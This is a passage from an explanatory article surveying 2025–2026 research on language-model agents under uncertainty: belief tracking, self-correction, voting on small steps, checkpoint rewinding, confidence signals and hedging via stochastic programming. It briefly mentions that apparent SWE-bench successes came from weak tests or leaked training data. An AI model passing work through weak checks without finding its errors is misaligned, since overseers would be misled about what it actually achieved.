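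In the Tiger problem, a standard test, an agent must open one of two doors and can listen before choosing. A tiger is behind one of them. Suppose each sound comes from the tiger's door 85% of the time. After one sound from the left, the belief state gives an 85% probability that the tiger is there. If the next sound comes from the right, the probability returns to 50%. An agent that had written "the tiger is on the left" after the first sound might dismiss the second as noise.

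Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, give this calculation to a separate program and show the language model only the resulting probabilities, not the log of past actions and observations. They argue that a model reading the log can choose differently after two histories that support the same conclusion just because they are worded differently. Their method improved results on the Tiger problem and a simulated cyberattack, including over a model that tracked its beliefs in words.

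The program needs a complete list of possible states and the correct values of T and Z, which an agent repairing a website rarely has. The calculation is also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's algorithm left out the prediction step, and this omission gives wrong probabilities whenever the world can change between observations.

*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser kind of belief state that needs no such model. The language model lists objects, their current states and the relations between them. Each state or relation comes with a confidence, its origin and any supporting evidence. The agent also lists what it still has to find out and do. A checker looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for claims that the observations don't support.

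The system also looks for what Luo and colleagues call belief trapping, in which an agent keeps acting without making meaningful progress. Over a window of recent updates, it measures the share of open questions or tasks that have stayed open (P), the share of updates that brought no progress (S), and how often the same situation recurred (R). It then calculates a health score,

H = 1 − P × max(S, R),

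separately for questions and tasks, and uses the lower result. If 80% of the questions stay open and 90% of the updates bring no progress, H is 0.28. When H falls to a set threshold, the system tells the agent to do something different, such as avoiding a repeated action or looking for new evidence.

Language models supply most of the inputs to this score. In practical tasks, the checker decides whether an update brought progress. In diagnostic tasks, progress means a large enough change in the confidence figures the agent wrote. The score can therefore detect an agent that is stuck, but not necessarily one that is wrong. If an agent confidently settles on the wrong cause, it closes the question and P falls. In one test on software failures, the system found trapping in 74% of Kimi-K3's runs and 53% of GLM-5.3's, yet Kimi-K3 was slightly more accurate.

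The full system did better than five other ways of managing an agent's history, on all four benchmarks and with all three language models. On simulated household chores with Qwen3.7-Plus, it succeeded in 88.8% of tasks, compared with 72.4% for the best alternative. Without the consistency check, its success rate fell to 73.9%. On RCA-100, where the agent has to find the causes of 103 software failures, the same model solved 40 cases with the full system and 25 with the raw history. It solved 32 without the consistency check and 35 without detecting trapping and recovering from it, though a difference of five cases could be due to chance.

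### Belief, memory or action?

These remedies assume that agents hold on to early conclusions too firmly. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. They asked five leading models to choose batches of experiments on seven sets of proteins, chemical reactions and materials, and showed them the results after each batch.

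They distinguished over-reaction from stubbornness using the fact that a rational agent can't predict which way its own belief will move. If it expected tomorrow's data to raise a 40% belief to 50%, it should already believe 50%. When an agent over-reacts, its beliefs overshoot and later reverse, so high beliefs tend to drop and low ones tend to rise. When it clings to its first opinion, its beliefs tend to keep moving in the same direction.

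A language model read 13,484 reasoning transcripts and estimated the agent's beliefs from each. Akke and colleagues compared these estimates with the experiments the agents chose and found a correlation of 0.76. They also corrected for errors in the estimates, because such errors can make a rational agent seem to over-react. If the language model misreads a steady 60% belief as 70%, its next estimate will probably be lower, even though the belief has not changed. After the correction, all five models tested as agents still over-reacted, with the largest changes after the first results.

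Agents could still be treating guesses as facts despite this finding. The results in the agent's history were real measurements, but a conclusion drawn from a few of them is tentative, and an agent that over-reacts treats it as more certain than it is. The models also tended to choose candidates close to those already in their history, even though 92% of the transcripts mentioned exploring. When Akke and colleagues removed the history, the models explored again. The over-reaction does make the problem harder to fix, because telling these models to trust their earlier beliefs less would probably make them over-react more.

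An agent can also hold the right belief and act against it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a small grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model saw the whole grid at every step and had no history to remember. In three cases, it walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

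Okcu and colleagues labeled beliefs with small classifiers rather than a language model. They trained the classifiers to use the model's internal activity to identify the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They also inferred from the agent's choices how much it valued each state. The belief–action gap is the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one, given the estimated belief. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. When the classifiers identified the state correctly both before and after reasoning, the gap was still 0.514 before and 0.288 after.

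After reasoning, the gap shrank even though the classifiers read the agent's position less precisely, so a clearer representation of the grid does not seem to explain the improvement. But the size of the gap depends on the inferred values, which predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after. Guessing among four directions would predict 25%. Okcu and colleagues also say that their measures do not identify the cause of each failure.

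The errors therefore seem to have different causes in different tasks. In the grid, no earlier information could have been lost, so the problem was in interpreting the scene or acting on it. Removing the history changed how the biochemical agents behaved, which suggests that the problem was in how they used their context. The LProp tests changed the handoff but kept the model and the later evidence the same, and they give good evidence that lost information causes some errors. Experiments like these, which change one thing at a time, reveal more about causes than labels on failed runs do.

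Written text may influence an agent's choices even when the model has better information internally. When Okcu and colleagues gave the agent part of its reasoning from a different decision, its chosen action followed that text. Editing its internal activity had much less effect. If this also holds for longer tasks, a false sentence in an agent's notes could override a correct belief.

### What a useful record contains, and what it costs

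A record that avoids these problems would state each claim, the agent's confidence in it, the evidence for it and what depends on it. For the failed payments, the record might look like this.

| Claim | Confidence | Evidence | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The update started the trouble | 90% | Payments stopped soon after the update | Claims 2, 3 and 4 |
| 2. The payment service is faulty | 90% if 1 is true | Its log shows errors | Claims 3 and 4 |
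| 3. A changed setting is the cause | 90% if 1 and 2 are true | The setting differs from last week's backup | Claim 4 |
| 4. Restoring the setting will fix it | 90% if 1 to 3 are true | The repair worked on a test copy | The decision to restore it |

The agent can work out from the second column that the whole chain is 66% likely, and see from the last column what to reconsider if a claim turns out to be false. If payments had already stopped an hour before the update, an agent without the last column might correct claim 1 but keep acting on the other three.

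Keeping such a record can require much more computation. On RCA-100, Luo and colleagues' system used 1.8 million tokens per case, about five times as many as with the raw history. Writing and checking beliefs took 84% of those tokens. The agent's own token use fell by 21%, but this offset little of the increase. Some of the improvement may also have come from the extra computation, since the comparison did not hold the number of tokens fixed.

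In the split-passage test with Qwen3-8B, LProp used 578 tokens per question, compared with 4,733 for a method that stores confidence and explanations as text and reflects on them. But LProp requires access to the model's internal state, which developers can't get when a company offers its model only through a text interface. Developers must also train LProp's components separately for each model. A short summary of the evidence requires neither internal access nor training, and it provided most of the benefit in Shi and colleagues' tests.

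The confidence figures also have to be right. If claims that an agent rates at 90% are true only 80% of the time, the chance that four of them in a row are true is 41%, not 66%.

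## Checking, replanning and undoing

A record of uncertain claims shows an agent where it might be wrong. To find out whether it is, the agent has to compare its forecast or conclusion with new information. If it finds a mistake, it has to repair whatever the mistake has already affected.

### Planning several steps and taking one

Engineers often control machines with imperfect models by replanning constantly. In model predictive control, the controller repeats four steps:

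1. Measure the current state.
2. Use the model to predict what many different action sequences would do over the next several steps, and choose the best sequence.
3. Carry out only the first action of that sequence.
4. Measure the new state, discard the rest of the plan and plan again.

The controller may never carry out the later actions in each plan, but they matter because they show where the first action leads. A driver who planned only one second ahead would brake too late for a bend.

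Suppose a boat has to follow a straight line, and its controller can move it sideways by any distance at each step. If a gust pushes the boat 2 metres off the line, a fixed plan leaves it 2 metres off for the rest of the trip. A controller that replans measures the 2-metre error and steers back to the line at the next step. The measurement replaces the predicted state, so the old error doesn't carry over into the new plan.

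A steady current has a different effect. Suppose it pushes the boat 0.3 metres to the right at every step, and the model leaves it out. With a fixed plan, the boat is 15 metres off after fifty steps. With replanning, the controller aims for the line at every step, and the boat ends up 0.3 metres to the right of it. The error stops growing but never disappears, because every new plan leaves out the current. If the controller corrects only half the deviation per step, the boat settles 0.6 metres off.

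To remove a persistent bias, the controller has to correct its model as well as its estimate of the state. It can compare each prediction with the next measurement and add the average difference to later forecasts. Averaging over several steps matters because some of the difference may be chance. If the differences were entirely random, adding only the latest one to the next forecast would make the typical error about 40% larger.

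Without such a correction, replanning can repeat a mistake indefinitely. For example, the robot with the false doorway on its map would walk to the wall, measure its position correctly and plan the same route again. Replanning also requires a new search at every step, and more frequent observations help only if the agent responds well to them. Some of the cloned policies that benefited from action chunking responded poorly to what they observed.

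### An agent that can repair its errors

Language-model agents rarely have a single number to measure and steer back to zero. The repair model from the section on failure rates, with its chance e of going wrong and chance r of getting back at each step, suits them better. If w(t) is the chance of being on the wrong track after t steps, then

w(t+1) = (1 − r)w(t) + e(1 − w(t)) = e + (1 − e − r)w(t).

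This has the same form as the rollout bound in the first section, with 1 − e − r in place of L. When that factor is between 0 and 1, w(t) settles at

e/(e + r).

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the agent goes about 100 steps before each error and then takes about 10 steps to correct it, so it spends about 9% of its steps in error. If the agent starts on the right track, its chance of being in error at a given step rises to about 9% within fifty steps and stays there however long the run continues.

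The model assumes that every error can be repaired, that one repair removes all the effects of an error, and that e and r are constant. The last assumption is false for an agent prone to self-conditioning. The result also describes only the agent's state at a given step. That is enough for a report the agent can revise before handing it in, but if the agent is sending payments, an error at any step matters, and the chance of a run with no errors is still 0.99ⁿ.

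Permanent errors bring back the exponential decline. The table shows the chance of being on the right track when the agent can repair no errors, all errors, or 19 out of 20.

| Steps | No repair | All errors repairable | One error in 20 permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 91% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 91% | 58% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0% | 91% | 1% |

In the last column, an agent on the right track makes a permanent error only once in 2,000 steps. Repairing the other errors still helps a lot, because the chance of success falls to one half after about 1,300 steps instead of 69. But getting better at repairing them can't stop the decline.

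An error the agent never notices has the same effect as a permanent one. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had a stronger model examine how the small model Qwen3-8B used software tools over many turns. The stronger model judged that 19.5% of steps contained an error and that the agent later corrected 18.7% of those errors, leaving about four in five uncorrected. The 18.7% is the share of errors ever corrected, not the chance of correction at each step, and some runs may have ended before the agent had time to recover.

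### Noticing an error

The repair rate r is the chance of noticing an error multiplied by the chance of then fixing it. Suppose an agent notices an error 10% of the time at each step and fixes 90% of those it notices. With e = 0.01, it spends 10% of its steps in error. Perfect fixing would lower this only to 9.1%, while noticing errors twice as often would lower it to 5.3%. False alarms can cancel that gain. If the agent that notices errors twice as often also spoils correct work at another 1% of steps, it again spends 10% of its steps in error.

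The simplest check is to ask the model to review its own work. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight leading models of the time to write valid scientific test questions, then criticise and revise them. The first attempts produced about one valid question on average, and the reviews brought only modest improvements. Models marketed for their reasoning did no better than the others.

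A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know the right answer, or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Tsui calls the proportional drop in corrections when the error appears to be the model's own the "blind spot". If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% after its own, the blind spot would be 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that did not reason before answering.

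Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge they needed to correct it. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which rarely show a writer correcting a mistake. Examples written by reasoning models contain many corrections, and training a model on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced its blind spot by 76%.

However, planted errors may be easier to correct than real ones. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they did not know the right answer or had some other difficulty finding the error.

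*Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 968 conversations with planted errors and found a similar gap in the use of software tools. The models reliably identified errors made by users but struggled with those made by assistants, and they were much worse at finding and repairing their own errors than at criticising another conversation.

A developer can use this gap by having the model review the work in a new session, where it receives the work as outside material. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this but does not measure the blind spot directly. A reviewer in a new session also does not see the reasoning that led to the mistake, but it may lack information from the original session.

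Tests, databases and measurements provide evidence that does not depend on the model detecting its own errors. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works on tasks with reliable outside feedback, but reliable feedback is hard to get. Chen and colleagues point to evidence that many apparent successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or leaked training data. If a wrong program passes its tests, the agent has less reason to look for the error.

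### Voting on very small steps

When no test is available, an agent can check an answer by asking the same question several times and comparing the results. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that uses this idea to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves.

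MAKER makes separate model calls for every move. Each call includes the solution strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The model returns the next move and the resulting positions. MAKER keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is independently right with probability p, and all wrong answers are the same (the worst case for voting), the right answer wins with probability

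1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The table applies this formula to answers that are right 99.9% of the time.

| Required lead, k | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect million-move run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Practically 0% |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote by which the winning answer must lead makes a wrong move about a thousand times less likely, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting also takes less computation when the steps are small. If each call had to produce a hundred moves, correct answers would be rarer and the system would need many more long attempts.

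MAKER also discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were wrong more often, and when suspicious answers were kept, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps. With OpenAI's small model gpt-4.1-mini and a required lead of three votes, MAKER solved the puzzle without a wrong move. It used more than three million calls, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

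Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a system can follow a known plan. It also relied on errors that differed between attempts. In two trial runs on 10,000 moves, the model got no move wrong in both.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) showed that voting makes the outcome worse when errors are consistent. In Checkers Jumping, a player swaps two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping them, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models made almost no errors on most moves but failed more than half the time on a few hard ones. If the right answer has a 40% chance and a single wrong answer has 60%, the right one wins the vote 23% of the time when the required lead is three, and only 2% of the time when it is ten.

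The LEAD method first asks the model for several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, it asks for eight-move forecasts from both the current position and the previous one. It counts what each forecast proposes for the current move, commits only that move and continues. A longer forecast can help because a wrong move may lead to a visible contradiction a few moves later, and the model can then correct the error.

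The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 50 attempts.

| Pieces on each side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

Voting therefore failed on most attempts at a 168-move puzzle, although it had worked for a million moves of another puzzle. Like model predictive control, LEAD looks several moves ahead and commits to one, but it doesn't then measure the result. It takes the next position from the model's own answer, so a wrong move that LEAD accepts can still ruin the run. If all the first answers give the same wrong move, LEAD never makes its longer forecasts. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models tend to fail on different moves, so a vote among several models might catch errors that one model repeats.

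### Training agents to recover

Li and Cai tried to raise the repair rate through training. Their method, ReflectPO, looks for places where a run looped or took a worse path than another run of the same task. A stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider. The software restores the situation at that point, and the agent continues with the hint. Training rewards the new actions if they improve the result, but removes the hint from the text so the agent learns to recover without it.

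Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average score on the two tool-use tests from 39.6 to 41.3. Assigning credit to individual actions more precisely added about two points, and practice at recovery added roughly two more, bringing the score to 45.4. The trained agent made fewer errors, and the share of errors it corrected was 2.5 percentage points higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the original errors in this kind of task would therefore still need another remedy.

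The method also needs a stronger model to write the hints and an environment that the software can restore during training. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) creates practice more simply, by planting errors in correct tool calls and training the model to diagnose each failure and write a working call. This improved recovery, but a failed call usually produces an error message, which makes it easier to detect than a call that succeeds with the wrong value.

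### Returning to a saved state

An agent that finds its mistake may still be unable to undo it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by saving the agent's context and working files throughout the run. When the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and context from that point and adds the note.

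In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files while leaving six deliberately damaged files unchanged. It ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files that did not match the originals. An agent that restarted got the originals back but lost its library repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts. AgentRewind returned to the point before cataloguing, kept the repairs and finished the task with the right setting.

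Zhuang and colleagues compared these strategies on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every failed submission, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. A run ended in failure after five submissions in a row missed the same requirement. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Strategy after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
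|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, with a safety monitor | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Return to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind's advantage over restarting was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 but not for the smaller model. The safety monitor, a small model that could block any action, nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate. False alarms may partly explain this, since the monitor also blocked an action whenever its verdict was unreadable.

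When AgentRewind restored GPT-5.4's context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, below the rate for simply continuing. The agent's history no longer matched the files, which gave it new false premises. Without the note about the failed attempt, success was 51.2%, probably because the agent repeated its mistakes.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and let two copies of the agent try again from the same final state. The copy that could return to a checkpoint completed 30% of the tasks, compared with 8% for the copy that could only continue. Rewinding therefore doesn't guarantee recovery, and it can't reverse effects outside the working files, such as a sent email or a request to another company's server. Neither copy had a limit on steps or tokens, so the results show what each strategy could eventually achieve, but not which works best under a fixed limit.

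After each submission, the program showed these agents what was still wrong, which gave them an advantage in detecting errors over the many agents that receive no such feedback.

### Warning signs during a run

An agent without an outside check could use falling confidence as a warning. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on deep-research tasks, in which an agent searches the web repeatedly to answer a difficult question. Five models reported their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers also calculated uncertainty from the models' token probabilities.

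AUROC measures how well each signal separated failed runs from successful ones. For confidence, it is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has lower confidence than a randomly chosen successful one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence at the final step scored 0.85 on average, but halfway through a run no signal scored above 0.60. Even 90% of the way through, every signal scored below 0.70, and combining them did not help.

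Li and colleagues attribute this to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search and starts another. On BrowseComp, one of the three tests, agents switched at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. Low confidence in a search that the agent is about to abandon is a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be right. Confidence had almost no correlation with success in the steps before the last switch, and the correlation rose steadily afterwards. But the last switch tends to come late, so some of the rise may be due to the agent being closer to an answer.

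The repair model also implies that early warnings are most informative when the agent rarely changes course, which is also when it most needs help. An agent on the wrong track now is more likely to be on the wrong track t steps later than an agent on the right track, and the difference in probability is (1 − e − r)ᵗ. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the difference after 20 steps is only 10 percentage points, but with r = 0.01 it is 67 points.

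Coding tasks fit this pattern, since commands change files and a bad start is harder to abandon. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, agents switched paths less often than on BrowseComp, and the AUROC halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of using an agent's confidence in research tasks. One made the agent stop and reflect whenever its confidence fell below 80. The other let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90, with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models tested and on all three benchmarks.

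When an agent has only read web pages, restarting requires little more than repeating the searches, but it can be a poor choice when the agent has built something. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 solved 70 of 89 tasks by continuing, 63 by restarting and 74 by returning to checkpoints.

A rule that restarts runs with low final confidence also misses many failures. With the threshold at 90%, the rule flagged 76% of the failed research runs, and 12% of the runs it flagged had succeeded. In the other 24% of failed runs, the agent was at least 90% confident in a wrong answer, so the rule would not have restarted them.

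## Hedging against one's own forecasts

An agent will not catch every wrong forecast, and it may catch some too late to undo the damage. It can limit the damage in advance by hedging, which means choosing a first step that gives up some payoff if the forecast is right in order to lose less if it is wrong.

Suppose an agent plans routes for a delivery van and forecasts that a bridge will be open. The direct road leads only to the bridge. A delivery this way is worth 100 if the bridge is open and nothing if it is closed, because the goods arrive too late. The river road is longer, but it passes a junction where the driver can see whether the bridge is open and take a ferry if it isn't. A delivery this way is worth 85 if the bridge is open and 70 if it is closed.

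If the forecast is right with probability p, the direct road is worth 100p on average and the river road is worth 85p + 70(1 − p), or 70 + 15p. The two are equal when p is 70/85, about 82%. Above that, the agent does better by committing to the direct road.

The forecast may depend on a chain of earlier ones, like the diagnosis of the failed payments. The bridge may open only if the repair is finished, which may depend on a delivery of steel, and so on. Suppose each forecast in the chain is 95% likely to be right if the earlier ones are, and one wrong forecast means a closed bridge. With n forecasts, the probability p that the bridge is open is then 0.95ⁿ.

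| Forecasts in the chain | Chance that all are right | Direct road | River road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0 | 84.3 |
| 3 | 85.7% | 85.7 | 82.9 |
| 4 | 81.5% | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| 10 | 59.9% | 59.9 | 79.0 |

The river road becomes the better choice at the fourth forecast. An agent that considered only its latest forecast would always take the direct road. With ten forecasts in the chain, that would cost it about 19 per trip.

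### Kinds of hedge

The river road is a hedge that keeps a later choice open, which is useful only if the driver learns something before making that choice. Suppose the ferry is worth 70 whether or not the bridge is open, and fog hides the bridge from the junction. With ten forecasts in the chain, the driver's best plan would then be to take the ferry every time, so the river road would be worth 70 instead of 79.

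*SCRAMPPI* (Srirangam, Jung and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to mobile robots. While a robot heads for its goal, it must always be able to reach a refuge, such as a charging station, within a set time. The software calculates all the states from which this is possible even under the worst disturbance it allows for, and the planner rejects routes that leave this set. An earlier method searched for a retreat by trying random manoeuvres, but a failed search did not prove that no retreat existed. The new calculation avoids this problem, but its memory use grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the robot's state.

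Other hedges work acceptably in every case and need no later decision. For example, the van might take a motorway that crosses the river elsewhere. This suits an agent that can't observe the outcome in time to react, but the agent can't benefit if the bridge turns out to be open. An agent can also buy information, such as by paying someone to check the bridge before the van leaves. If the forecast was right, the agent has lost only the fee. The calculations below leave out the motorway.

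A cautious plan doesn't always hedge against a wrong forecast. If the driver takes the direct road slowly, the trip might be worth 90 with the bridge open and still nothing with it closed, so the agent gives up 10 and gains no protection. Leaving the goods until the next day might be worth 60 whether the bridge is open or closed. That protects against a closed bridge, but the river road is worth more in both cases.

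*PA-SaR* (2026), a study of simulated search-and-rescue robots, shows that a fixed safety margin can make collision-free runs less common. A controller with no margin finished 97.2% of its runs, but only 50.2% without a collision. A fixed margin prevented all collisions with terrain and victims, but the robot waited when it had no escape route, which exposed it to fire for longer, and the share of runs finished without any collision fell to 34.4%. A margin that adapted to the situation raised that share to 81.2%.

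Two hedges can also give similar protection but reduce performance by different amounts. In *DR2-MPPI* (2026), two planners with the same effective safety margin of 1.88 metres each completed 100 runs without a collision, but one had an average cost of 7.29 and the other 9.95. One hundred runs without a collision cannot rule out a collision rate of up to about 3%, so the planner with the higher average cost may still have been somewhat safer.

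### Deciding before the facts are known

Stochastic programming generalises the choice between the two roads. In its two-stage form, the agent makes a first decision, a random event follows, and the agent then makes a second decision to correct the result. The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, calls the ability to make such corrections recourse. If x is the first decision and ξ the random event, the agent chooses x to minimise

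c·x + E[Q(x, ξ)].

Here c·x is the cost of the first decision and E is the average over all possible events. Q(x, ξ) is the cost of the best correction y once the event is known:

Q(x, ξ) = the lowest value of q(ξ)·y such that W(ξ)y = h(ξ) − T(ξ)x and y ≥ 0.

The constraint describes what the correction must achieve, and the term T(ξ)x shows how this depends on the first decision. For the van, x is the road, ξ is the state of the bridge, and y is the choice between bridge and ferry. *Stochastic Programs with Recourse* points out that the second problem may have no solution. This happens if the van is on the direct road and the bridge is closed.

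An agent must make the same first decision in all scenarios that it can't yet tell apart. This rule, called non-anticipativity, is easy to break by accident. An agent might find the best plan for each scenario separately, which gives the direct road if the bridge is open and the river road if it is closed. With ten forecasts, these plans would earn 0.599 × 100 + 0.401 × 70, or about 88, on average. But to follow them, the agent would have to know before leaving whether the bridge is open. Without knowing that, it can earn only 79.

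The difference of 9 is the expected value of perfect information. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* describes it as an upper limit on what a survey or other investigation is worth. The value of the stochastic solution measures what the agent gains by planning for several outcomes instead of one reference scenario, usually the average. With only two outcomes, the natural reference scenario is that the forecast comes true. An agent planning only for that scenario would take the direct road, so the value of the stochastic solution is the river road's advantage over the direct road, if any.

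| Forecasts in the chain | Value of perfect information | Value of the stochastic solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 19.1 |

Information about the bridge is worth most near the 82% threshold, where the two roads look about equally good to the agent. With four forecasts, finding out about the bridge is worth 12.2, while choosing the better road without that information gains only 0.8. With ten forecasts, the choice of road matters more than the information.

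Imperfect information can be worth much less. Suppose someone reports on the bridge before the van leaves, and the report is right 80% of the time whether the bridge is open or closed. With ten forecasts in the chain, a report that the bridge is open raises the agent's confidence from 60% to 86%, which is enough to choose the direct road. The report is worth about 1.6 per trip. If it were right only 70% of the time, a report that the bridge is open would raise the agent's confidence only to 78%. The agent would then take the river road either way, so the report would be worth nothing even though it contains real evidence.

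Gamma-Opt's *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions* gives the example of a farmer who has to divide land among crops before knowing whether yields will be average, 20% lower or 20% higher, with each case equally likely. The best plan for all three cases earns $108,390 on average. A plan made for average yields earns $107,240 on average, so the value of the stochastic solution is $1,150. Perfect information would be worth $7,016.

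Planning for average yields therefore costs the farmer only about 1% of the profit. But the forecast profit under that plan is $118,600, which is $11,360 more than it earns on average. A nearly optimal plan can still come with a poor forecast of its result. If the farmer borrowed money based on that forecast, the error would matter even though the choice of crops was sound.

Developers often replace uncertain quantities with their averages because the full stochastic problem is hard to solve. In *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming*, Maggioni and Wallace (2012) consider what to do when that problem is too difficult to solve, but solving it would give a much better expected result than using averages.

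### Average, worst case, regret and tail risk

The calculations so far compare the roads by their average payoff. An agent might instead choose the action with the best worst case, or the one with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between an action's payoff and the best action's payoff in the same circumstances. It is 70 for the direct road if the bridge is closed and 15 for the river road if the bridge is open.

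Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average payoff over a chosen percentage of outcomes, starting from the worst. If the agent chooses 10% and its forecast is 95% reliable, the bridge is closed on half of those worst trips, so the direct road averages 50 and the river road 77.5. The table compares the four criteria at this level of confidence.

| Criterion | Direct road | River road | Confidence needed for the direct road |
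|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 95.0 | 84.3 | Above 82% |
| Worst payoff | 0 | 70 | Certainty |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 70 | 15 | Certainty |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 50 | 77.5 | Above 98.2% |

Average earnings can be a poor guide when a single bad result is ruinous. If one failed delivery would bankrupt the company, high earnings on other trips won't prevent that. The calculated average is also wrong if the probabilities behind it are wrong. Suppose the agent believes that each of three forecasts is 95% reliable when the true figure is 90%. It takes the direct road, expecting to earn 85.7, but earns 72.9 on average. The river road would have earned 80.9.

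The probabilities an agent assigns to outcomes of its own chosen plan are especially suspect. The driving system in *SAFER* (2026) predicted its risk of collision as it drove, and before the collisions it had, its median estimate stayed below 2% until impact. The estimates still ranked dangerous moments above safe ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.89 two seconds before impact, but a hedge based on their size would often have come too late. The optimiser's curse may partly explain the low estimates, because a planner that avoids plans it considers risky tends to choose plans whose risk it has underestimated.

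The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but the result depends on which cases the agent includes. Suppose it adds a remote possibility that the bridge is closed and the ferry isn't running either. The direct road still scores 0, while the longer river road might score −5 because of the wasted fuel. The rule now favours the direct road, even if the new case has a one-in-a-million chance. Planning for the worst can also stop a robot altogether. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mentions this known risk as the "frozen robot problem".

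Minimax regret accounts for missed gains, but adding an option that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the agent could also take the direct road with an overloaded van, for a payoff of 160 if the bridge is open and −50 if it is closed. The largest regret is then 120 for the overloaded van, 75 for the river road and 70 for the direct road with a normal load, so the agent would switch from the river road to the direct road with a normal load.

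CVaR equals the average if the agent looks at all trips instead of the worst 10%, and it approaches the worst case as that share shrinks. The choice of share is partly a matter of taste, and the estimate depends on rare events, about which the agent usually has little data. CVaR can also be too cautious for a decision the agent repeats many times. At 95% confidence, an agent that takes the river road for every trip gives up 10.75 per trip on average, or about 10,750 over a thousand trips. In *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (2021), developers can adjust the level of risk according to how much they trust their model of other drivers.

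### When planning on the best estimate is enough

In some problems, hedging gains nothing. Suppose the boat from the previous section is x metres off its line, the controller moves it by u, and a gust with an average of zero moves it by a further w. If the cost is the square of the final distance from the line, the expected cost is

(x + u)² + variance of w.

The controller can't influence the second term, so the best action is u = −x, the same as without gusts. This property is called certainty equivalence. It also holds over many steps if the system is linear, the objective is quadratic and the noise is added to the state. The agent can then treat its best estimate as the truth and still act optimally.

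The best plan can change when any of these conditions fails. If there are rocks just to the right of the line, the cost is no longer quadratic, and the boat should keep to the left. If the gusts change how strongly the rudder works, the noise is no longer additive. For example, when the rudder's effect varies with a standard deviation of 50%, the expected cost is (x + u)² + 0.25u², and the boat should steer back only 80% of the way. The bridge example also breaks the conditions, because the van can't cross part of a closed bridge.

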